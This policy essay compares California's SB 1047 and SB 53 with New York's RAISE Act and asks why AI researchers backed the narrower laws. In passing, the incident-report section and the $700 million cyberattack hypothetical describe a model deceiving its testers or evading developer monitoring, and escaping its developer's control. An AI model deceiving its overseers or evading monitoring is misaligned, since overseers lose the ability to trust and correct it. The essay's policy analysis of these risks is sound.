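# Why AI researchers who backed California's SB 1047 supported narrower transparency bills in 2025

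## From the veto of SB 1047 to the laws of 2025

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies training the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those that did not. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California adopted SB 53 and New York adopted the RAISE Act, narrower laws that mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Many of the prominent AI researchers who had backed SB 1047 also backed these bills, although the new laws left out much of what had made SB 1047 contentious.

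### Liability, penalties and disclosure

When one person hurts another by accident, the usual remedy is a lawsuit for damages, in which the injured person usually has to prove negligence. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, the care that a sensible person or firm would take to avoid foreseeable harm. A shopkeeper who leaves a spilt drink on the floor all afternoon will probably have to pay a customer who slips on it, but probably owes nothing if the customer slips ten seconds after the spill. This is already the general rule in California. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cited the civil code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". Nothing in that rule exempts AI companies, so developers faced some liability before anyone drafted an AI bill.

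Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. In California, for example, a dog's owner is generally liable if it bites a visitor, even if the owner was careful and the dog had always been gentle. The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor instead used the reasonable-care standard. Press summaries tended to blur this distinction. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025), for instance, described a bill that "would have held large companies liable for harm caused by their technology", which sounds more like strict liability than a reasonable-care standard.

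Victims receive damages only after they have been hurt, so damages prevent harm only to the extent that people expect to pay them and take care beforehand. A civil penalty is a fine that public authorities can seek even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a driver who parks in front of a fire hydrant gets a ticket even if there is no fire.

Mandatory disclosure requires a company to tell people something but doesn't otherwise restrict what the company does. For example, a food manufacturer has to print the sugar content on the packet but may add as much sugar as it likes. Whether the label does any good depends on who reads it and what they do with the information.

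Real bills mix these tools. A disclosure rule without a penalty is close to a request, so SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek fines from companies that do not comply. SB 1047 also required a good deal of disclosure. The useful distinction is between liability-style bills, which rely chiefly on legal responsibility for failing to prevent harm, and transparency-style bills, which rely chiefly on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the legislator who wrote both California bills describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, wrote more cautiously that SB 1047 would impose "a form of liability", which is probably the better description.

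### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the state Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Serious opposition came over the summer. TIME reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website urging citizens to write to the legislature against the bill, and that the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. Industry groups and investors argued that the bill would stifle innovation and hurt developers who release their models openly.

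Researchers were split. On 7 August 2024 four professors wrote to the leaders of the legislature and to Newsom in support of the bill:

- Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and often nicknamed "godfathers of AI"
- Stuart Russell, whose textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the standard one in the field
- Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a founding figure of internet law, and so the one signatory who is not an AI researcher

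Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and a pioneer of computer vision. TIME noted that Li's start-up had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, but this is not evidence that she opposed the bill for the investors' reasons.

Eight days after the letter, Wiener amended the bill substantially in response to industry advice. According to Bustamante, the changes included removing a penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm with the more familiar "reasonable care". The four professors had therefore endorsed a stricter text than the one that reached the governor. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate then approved the changes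 by 30 to 9, although only one senator had voted against the earlier, stricter version.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only models above a certain cost and amount of computing power. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any rules to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and to be able to keep pace with the technology. These objections reflected a worry about curtailing innovation in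 a state that, by his count, was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

In his veto message, Newsom still supported AI safety legislation. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

Newsom's veto message does not explain why liability disappeared between 2024 and 2025. Newsom did not object to liability in it, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The main stated complaint, that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, applies about as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Both bills start from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 does partly meet the demand for adaptability, since a state department must recommend updates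 to its definitions every year.

### California's second attempt

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help the state work out its approach to AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. This effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of the three had publicly opposed the bill, and none had signed the professors' letter. The group's final report, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting.

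Wiener had meanwhile introduced a narrow first version of SB 53 early in 2025, largely to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) says some supporters of AI safety legislation were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements. The Senate passed this version with no votes against.

At the start of July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The vote reduced the threat of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 9 July, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill that drew on the working group's report. One of his posts announcing the change ended "No liability". Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, praised the new version as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

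Amendments narrowed the bill further before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists about a dozen such changes, made "to address opposition concerns". One removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and another cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature cleared the bill on 13 September, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025). This version was weaker than the one Wiener had announced in July, which was already much weaker than SB 1047.

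Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In a statement accompanying *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that the governor's office helped shape the text before it reached him. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law as a move towards the principles in their report. Li had opposed SB 1047, so at least one prominent opponent of that bill had joined its supporters in welcoming SB 53.

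### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill began separately. Alex Bores, a former data scientist with a master's degree in computer science, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in the State Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the State Senate later that month. Both houses passed it on 12 June, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), nearly four weeks before SB 53 became a transparency bill.

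The bill then sat for six months. By tradition, New York lawmakers do not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it, which may not happen until December if the bill is controversial. The delay gives the governor a strong bargaining position. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that governors can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed through a process called a chapter amendment. The governor signs the original text, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year.

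City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing New York's entire bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The two sides seemed stuck for a while, but the legislators eventually accepted the California text as a base and won back several additions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They lost a provision that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models.

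Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said she wanted changes because the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Preemption was also an issue again. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted.

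The sponsors presented the result as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Both had an obvious interest in praising the law, but their claims were defensible on the narrow comparison with California.

The legislature finished passing the chapter amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one, as the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. People who endorsed the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 were therefore backing a bill that could still have kept an unsafe model off the market, which the final law cannot do.

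### The question

In their August 2024 letter, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Taken literally, this implies that a narrower law would be ineffective, which makes later support for one hard to explain.

One explanation is that the researchers changed their minds about policy, and came to think that a state should first find out what developers are doing and what goes wrong, then settle questions of liability once it has that evidence. Another is that they still wanted what SB 1047 offered but settled for a bill that could pass, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047 and federal politicians kept trying to preempt state laws. Some critics largely accept this second explanation but think the researchers made a bad trade, because liability was the part of SB 1047 worth having.

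The researchers may have neither changed their minds nor acted strategically. Someone who wants a strong law can still think a weak one is better than nothing, and sign a letter supporting each in successive years.

What politicians said and did cannot settle why the researchers supported the narrower bills. Wiener, Bores, Gounardes and the two governors decided what went into the bills, and the researchers decided only whether to support them. "No liability" was Wiener's phrase, so it is evidence only of his views. Better evidence of the researchers' views would be whether they ever said SB 1047 had been a mistake, and whether they kept asking for liability once the narrower laws were in place.

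## What SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act required

How much the researchers gave up by backing the 2025 bills depends on what was in them. It also depends on which version is meant, because New York's bill changed so much on its way into law that it is best to treat it as three texts. That makes five in all:

- SB 1047 as Newsom vetoed it: the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024)
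- the first draft of RAISE, which Bores introduced in March 2025: the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)
- RAISE as both houses passed it in June 2025: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)
- SB 53 as Newsom signed it: the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)
- RAISE as amended in March 2026, in the text that the New York State Senate publishes

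| | SB 1047 as vetoed | RAISE, first draft | RAISE as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations, costing over $100m; some large fine-tunes | Those with at least one frontier model and over $100m in total training compute | Nearly the same as the first draft | Any with a model over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Same as SB 53 |
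| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500m damage | 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1bn damage | Same as the first draft | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1bn damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Same as the first draft | None, but must follow its own safety plan | Same as SB 53 |
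| Bar on release | Yes, at unreasonable risk | Yes, at unreasonable risk | Yes, at unreasonable risk | No | Only if the developer has not filed a disclosure statement and paid its fee |
| Safety plan | Published; must be good enough to meet the duty of care | Published; must appropriately reduce risk | Same as the first draft | Published; must cover ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly | None | None | None |
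| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, including contractors | None | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%; also damages | 5% of the compute cost of all its frontier models, then 15% | $10m, then $30m | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |
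| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office |

### Developers and harms

All five texts use a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 and the first two versions of RAISE also set a minimum training cost of $100 million. SB 53 sorts companies by revenue instead of training cost. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

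A frontier developer below that line has much less to do and doesn't need a safety plan. With each new model it must publish a short report covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap.

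New York's legislators also tried to cover distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) noted that OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying ChatGPT in this way. The version of the bill that passed in June covered only distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, and the amended law does not mention distillation.

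The bills set different thresholds for how severe a harm must be. SB 1047 set the threshold for "critical harm" at mass casualties, a term it left undefined, or $500 million in damage, which would have risen with inflation from 2026. The harm could come from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or criminal conduct by a model with limited human oversight. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

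The first two versions of RAISE doubled SB 1047's damage threshold to $1 billion, set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and had no catch-all. SB 53's threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in a single incident. Its casualty threshold is therefore lower than the one in the bill New York's legislature passed. Unlike the earlier texts, SB 53 also lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a separate way a catastrophe could occur.

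### Before a model's release

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

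A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so it contained no liability shield, and a developer with an excellent plan could still have lost in court.

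SB 1047 inspired Bores's first draft. In a memo that MultiState quoted, he summarized the draft as four requirements: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, don't fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He called this "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect", almost the same phrase the four professors had used for SB 1047. MultiState also listed a fifth requirement that Bores had left out, not to deploy unsafe models. By June the bill no longer required outside review or protected employees who flagged risks, but it still banned deploying unsafe models. The 2026 amendment removed that ban too, leaving the safety plan and the incident reports.

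SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety plan, but it doesn't impose a duty of reasonable care or bar the release of any model. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before a release, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

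SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in how good the plan has to be. SB 1047 required the plan to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if carried out successfully. SB 53 only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so an accurate description of weak precautions would probably be enough. Companies have some reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking a demanding plan but not for writing a lax one that covers all ten topics.

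SB 53's opening findings state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But findings explain why a legislature passed a law, and this one doesn't require anyone to do anything.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new model. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. This second duty matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

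When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon copied most of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety plans and transparency reports under the two laws as identical, although New York is slightly more demanding because it requires the plan to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic.

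New York also added a registration system. A large frontier developer must file a statement of its owners and contact details, and pay its share of the cost of running a new office in the Department of Financial Services, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This technically bars release until the developer registers, but the requirement has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because it can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could expand its disclosure rules without passing another law.

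### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 1047 would have required every developer it covered to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Bores's first draft of the RAISE Act contained much the same requirement.

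Neither the RAISE Act bill that passed in June, which Hochul signed in December, nor the amendment that replaced it contains an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mistakenly lists an annual independent audit among the duties in the Act she signed. The law firm probably relied on a version from between March and June, since it says developers send the audit report to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, an agency the March draft doesn't mention.

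The late-summer amendments also removed SB 53's planned audits. Under the law Newsom signed, a large frontier developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and disclose in each transparency report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could presumably comply by stating that none were. A separate bill in the New York State Legislature would bring back a form of outside checking by having the new state office accredit firms to verify that developers follow their own safety plans.

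The definition of a reportable incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline, though the deadline is the more obvious difference between the bills. SB 1047 and the first two versions of RAISE covered near misses. They required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of its controls, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

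SB 53 covers far fewer near misses. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The one near miss that clearly remains is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Even that doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, so although New York kept its short deadline, it gave up reports of many events that the June bill would have covered.

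SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are meant mainly to keep the government informed, but they leave a large gap in the reporting of stolen model weights. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have nothing to report until the theft led to someone's death or injury, or to a catastrophe. Under SB 1047 or the June version of RAISE, the developer would have had to tell the state within 72 hours of finding out, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

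Whistleblower protection also narrowed, though not in every respect. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

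SB 53's new whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, these employees must reasonably believe either that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public or that the company has broken the Act. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 makes it easier for a protected employee to win a retaliation case. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act would have made a company pay up to $10,000 to each employee it retaliated against, but the two later versions have no whistleblower section.

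### Penalties and lawsuits

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. These fines would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its safety plan would normally have faced a court order to publish it, but not one of these fines.

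The attorney general could also have sought monetary damages, including punitive damages. The bill would have voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers. It would also have limited the "corporate veil", the general rule that one company is not responsible for the debts of another in the same group. Courts would have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the group had purposely and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability and if that structure would have obstructed the recovery of money owed.

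New York's first draft copied both of these clauses but left out the claim for damages. Its fines were a smaller percentage than SB 1047's, but the percentage applied to the computing cost of all the company's frontier models, which could be a larger sum. By June both clauses were gone, and fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages. SB 1047's caps were 10 and 30 percent of a model's computing cost, so they would have been about the same for a model that only just met its main cost test of $100 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

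As amended, SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face one. But the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt to fine a company for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or breaking its own safety plan. In this narrow respect SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047, which set no such fine for a harmless failure to publish.

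None of the five texts gives people injured by an AI system a new right to sue, and the last two versions of RAISE expressly rule one out. All five leave existing remedies in place, so someone who could have sued a developer for negligence before SB 53 can still do so.

### A $700 million cyberattack

To see how much these differences matter, suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train its first frontier model. A safeguard meant to stop the model from breaking into other people's computer systems doesn't work, and the model deceives its testers about this. Six months after the company releases the model, a criminal gang tells it to attack an electricity company, and it plans and carries out most of the attack by itself. The attack causes $700 million in damage but injures nobody.

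Under SB 1047, this is a critical harm because the loss is above $500 million and the target is critical infrastructure. At 3 percent annual inflation, the threshold would take more than eleven years to pass $700 million, so adjusting for it would not change the answer soon.

The developer would not have been automatically liable. Before release, it would have had to test the model, keep records and take reasonable care over its safeguards. The attorney general would have had a strong case if testers had noticed strange results and managers had released the model anyway, but the company would probably have won if the model's deception would have fooled any careful developer.

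There is some doubt about this because the clause barring release refers to an "unreasonable risk" and doesn't mention care or knowledge. A state lawyer could have argued that the company violated the clause even though nobody could have known about the faulty safeguard. However, the bill's section on penalties describes reasonable care as the standard for the developer's duties, which weakens that argument.

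If the company lost, it could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, damages that might have been much larger, and an order to withdraw the model. It would also have had to report the incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. An auditor would have checked its compliance each year, but might have missed the deception too.

A loss of $700 million would have fallen short of the $1 billion threshold for critical harm in both the first draft of the RAISE Act and the version that passed. The company could still have violated either version, because both prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm, whether or not that harm occurred. The attorney general would have had to show that the attack could easily have been worse, and the $700 million loss would have been good evidence of that.

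The gang's part in the attack, including its choice of target, would have made the case harder under the June text than under the March draft. Under the March draft, a harm that a human inflicted could count against the developer if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, it could count only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security would have been a reasonable way to prevent it. The March draft also required only that the model act with "limited" human intervention, while the June text required "no meaningful" intervention.

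On these figures, the largest possible first fine is $10 million under both versions. The March draft would have allowed 5 percent of $200 million, and the June text has a fixed cap of $10 million. Neither version let the state claim damages. Both would have required the company to report the failed safeguard within 72 hours of learning about it, if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm.

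**SB 53** requires the company to have a published safety plan and to publish a summary of its risk assessments before release, but nothing in the Act stops the release. If the summary wrongly suggests that the safeguard works, SB 53 excuses the statement as long as the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

The company probably doesn't have to report the attack itself, since the damage is below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. It may have to report the model's deception, depending on what the test was for. If the testers were measuring the model's hacking skills and it deceived them unprompted, the company probably has to report the deception, as long as it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to if they designed the test to see whether the model would deceive them. Any report is due within 15 days of the company discovering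 the incident.

Whether the state can fine the company depends mostly on what the company promised. If the company committed in its plan to having a second team check every safeguard, then skipped the check to meet a launch date, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for that violation. Skipping the check is not a violation if the plan didn't promise it and the company followed the plan and reported honestly.

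**RAISE as amended.** After the law takes effect in 2027, a company whose model operates in New York would face almost the same requirements as under SB 53. It would have 72 hours to report the deception instead of 15 days, a repeat violation could cost it up to $3 million, and it would need a current disclosure statement on file.

If the attack instead caused $1.2 billion in damage, it would pass the damage threshold in every text, and the company would probably have to report it under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. But the company still would not face a fine under either law for having released a dangerous model. The newer laws are weaker on this case mainly because they contain no duty to prevent the harm, and only secondarily because their damage threshold is higher.

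Whichever text applied, the electricity company could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law. The company would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, and the developer would no doubt blame the gang. A published safety plan might help the company as evidence of which precautions the developer considered appropriate.

### How well the label fits

SB 1047 was only partly a liability bill, although people often describe the change from it to the 2025 laws as a move from liability to transparency, as Wiener does. It did not impose strict liability or create a new right for victims to sue, and most of its text concerned safety plans, testing, audits and reports. It still seems fair to call it a liability-style bill, because those duties got their force from the prospect of the state suing for damages and large fines after a developer's carelessness had caused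 a disaster.

The June version of New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify. Opponents attacked it as a liability measure. The R Street Institute (2025) and other groups objected in a joint letter to an "exceptionally broad and potentially unmanageable liability standard" that would make developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models. Writing for the trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2025) said in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would "misplace liability on developers".

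They had a point about misuse, which could count against a developer in every version of New York's bill before the amendment. But the bill never let anyone claim damages for a catastrophe. The attorney general could fine a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous, or ask a court to stop it, even if no one had been hurt.

The bar on release is closer to ordinary safety regulation, like a rule against selling cars with faulty brakes, than to liability for accidents. It isn't a transparency requirement either, although it sits in a section headed "Transparency requirements". RAISE can be accurately called a transparency law only after its 2026 amendment.

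SB 53 is a transparency-style law, but California did not give up liability in return for more transparency, because on several points SB 1047 would have required more disclosure to the state. SB 1047 would have required published audits, reports of stolen weights, test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. SB 53 has none of these requirements, though it did add some disclosure, notably public summaries of risk assessments and regular summaries on internal use.

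SB 1047 would have let the state hold developers to a standard of care that they had not written themselves, with courts judging whether they had been careful enough. SB 53 dropped that power and instead requires developers to do what they have publicly said they will do. It did not remove liability in general.

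## What the researchers signed and said

The four professors made their fullest case in August 2024. Much of what they and other academics said about the 2025 bills was limited to a few sentences in other people's press releases, so their reasons for supporting SB 1047 are much clearer than their reasons for supporting SB 53 or RAISE.

### The case for SB 1047

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum", partly to answer opponents who thought it heavy-handed. They then listed what the bill left out. It had no licensing system, and companies would not need a government agency's permission to train or release a model. Companies would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. The professors called this "remarkably light-touch" given the scale of the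 risks. But they also warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake". That warning is harder to reconcile with later support for a law that left out several of those measures.

The professors worried that people would use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the danger would grow as companies built agents that could act without human direction. They could not say exactly when, but thought some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". Companies had promised to take precautions, but had "massive incentives to do otherwise". The professors compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and governments had worked to make safe. They cited Boeing as an example of what can go wrong when regulators let a manufacturer regulate itself.

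Some investors had dismissed these risks as science fiction. The professors replied that companies should then not mind being accountable for reducing them. This is a weak argument, because a company has to pay for tests, records and audits whether or not the danger is real. Their better answer was that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have to pay. They added that large developers had already promised many of the same measures, and that a company couldn't escape the law by moving its headquarters, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.

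The professors would have preferred a federal law, but they thought Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That made it harder for agencies to extend existing laws to AI, so the professors thought states had to act.

The professors wrote little about liability in their letter. They did not mention the fines or damages that the attorney general could have sought, and they brought up strict liability only to reassure readers that the bill did not impose it. They singled out whistleblower protection for strong support because employees at some frontier developers had described "reckless" development. SB 53 kept a narrower version of that protection but dropped the legal duty to take adequate precautions, which the professors had also wanted.

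Bengio made a similar case in Fortune on 15 August (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2024), replying to Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the bill in the same magazine. He wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". He also said, in both the article and the letter, that companies would assess their own risks. These two points are compatible only because SB 1047 also relied on outside audits and a standard of care that courts could enforce. SB 53 has neither, so it does much worse by Bengio's standard.

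Bengio had supported open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, throughout his career, but he did not think it was always good. He pointed to an openly released model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images, and said nobody could now take the model back. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only those still under their control. Bengio said this exception was meant to let open-source developers comply.

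Eight days after signing the letter, Bengio hoped that "additional key amendments" could address some of the industry's main concerns while keeping the spirit of the bill, and Wiener amended it that same day. Bengio was thus already willing to accept less than the "bare minimum", which makes his later support for weaker bills less surprising. However, the August amendments kept a duty of care, which SB 53 lacks.

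Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article, which could mean anything from introducing Bengio to an editor to helping with the draft. Several passages closely follow the letter, including one about California's past leadership on green energy and consumer privacy. The overlap is unsurprising, since Bengio had signed the letter, but it makes the article weaker independent evidence of his reasons than a newly written piece would be.

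Hinton also made a statement separate from the letter. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Wiener's office, he called SB 1047 "a very sensible approach" and said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". This is the closest any of the four came in these 2024 texts to praising the bill for its penalties, though he may have meant binding rules in general.

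Hinton may have been describing the bill as it stood before its August amendments. Wiener's staff used the release to announce the Assembly's vote of 28 August, but they also wrote that Bengio's article had come out "today", when Fortune had published it 13 days earlier. They had probably reused text from an older release.

### SB 813 and legal protection for developers

The next California bill that all four professors backed, SB 813, would have given some developers *more* protection from lawsuits. On 17 April 2025 they and 17 other people signed a letter of support published by Fathom (2025), an AI policy non-profit.

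Under SB 813, California's attorney general would accredit private bodies called multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. Independent experts, civil society leaders and people from industry would sit on these bodies, write public safety standards and update them as the technology changed. The bill also provided for outside assessments. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive "certain legal protections under state law".

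This is a liability shield. Suppose a company's AI system gives faulty instructions to a factory machine, and a worker loses a hand. Under ordinary negligence law, the company can point out that it followed an industry standard, but a court may decide that the standard was too low. SB 1047 took much the same approach.

A liability shield makes compliance a stronger defense. A strong shield could end a worker's lawsuit once the company showed it had met the standard, while a weaker one might only require the worker to produce more evidence. The signatories did not specify which lawsuits the shield would affect or how strong it would be, so their letter doesn't show how much liability they were willing to give up.

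People who support SB 813 can also consider liability useful, because a developer that doesn't fear being sued has little reason to accept outside standards in return for protection from lawsuits.

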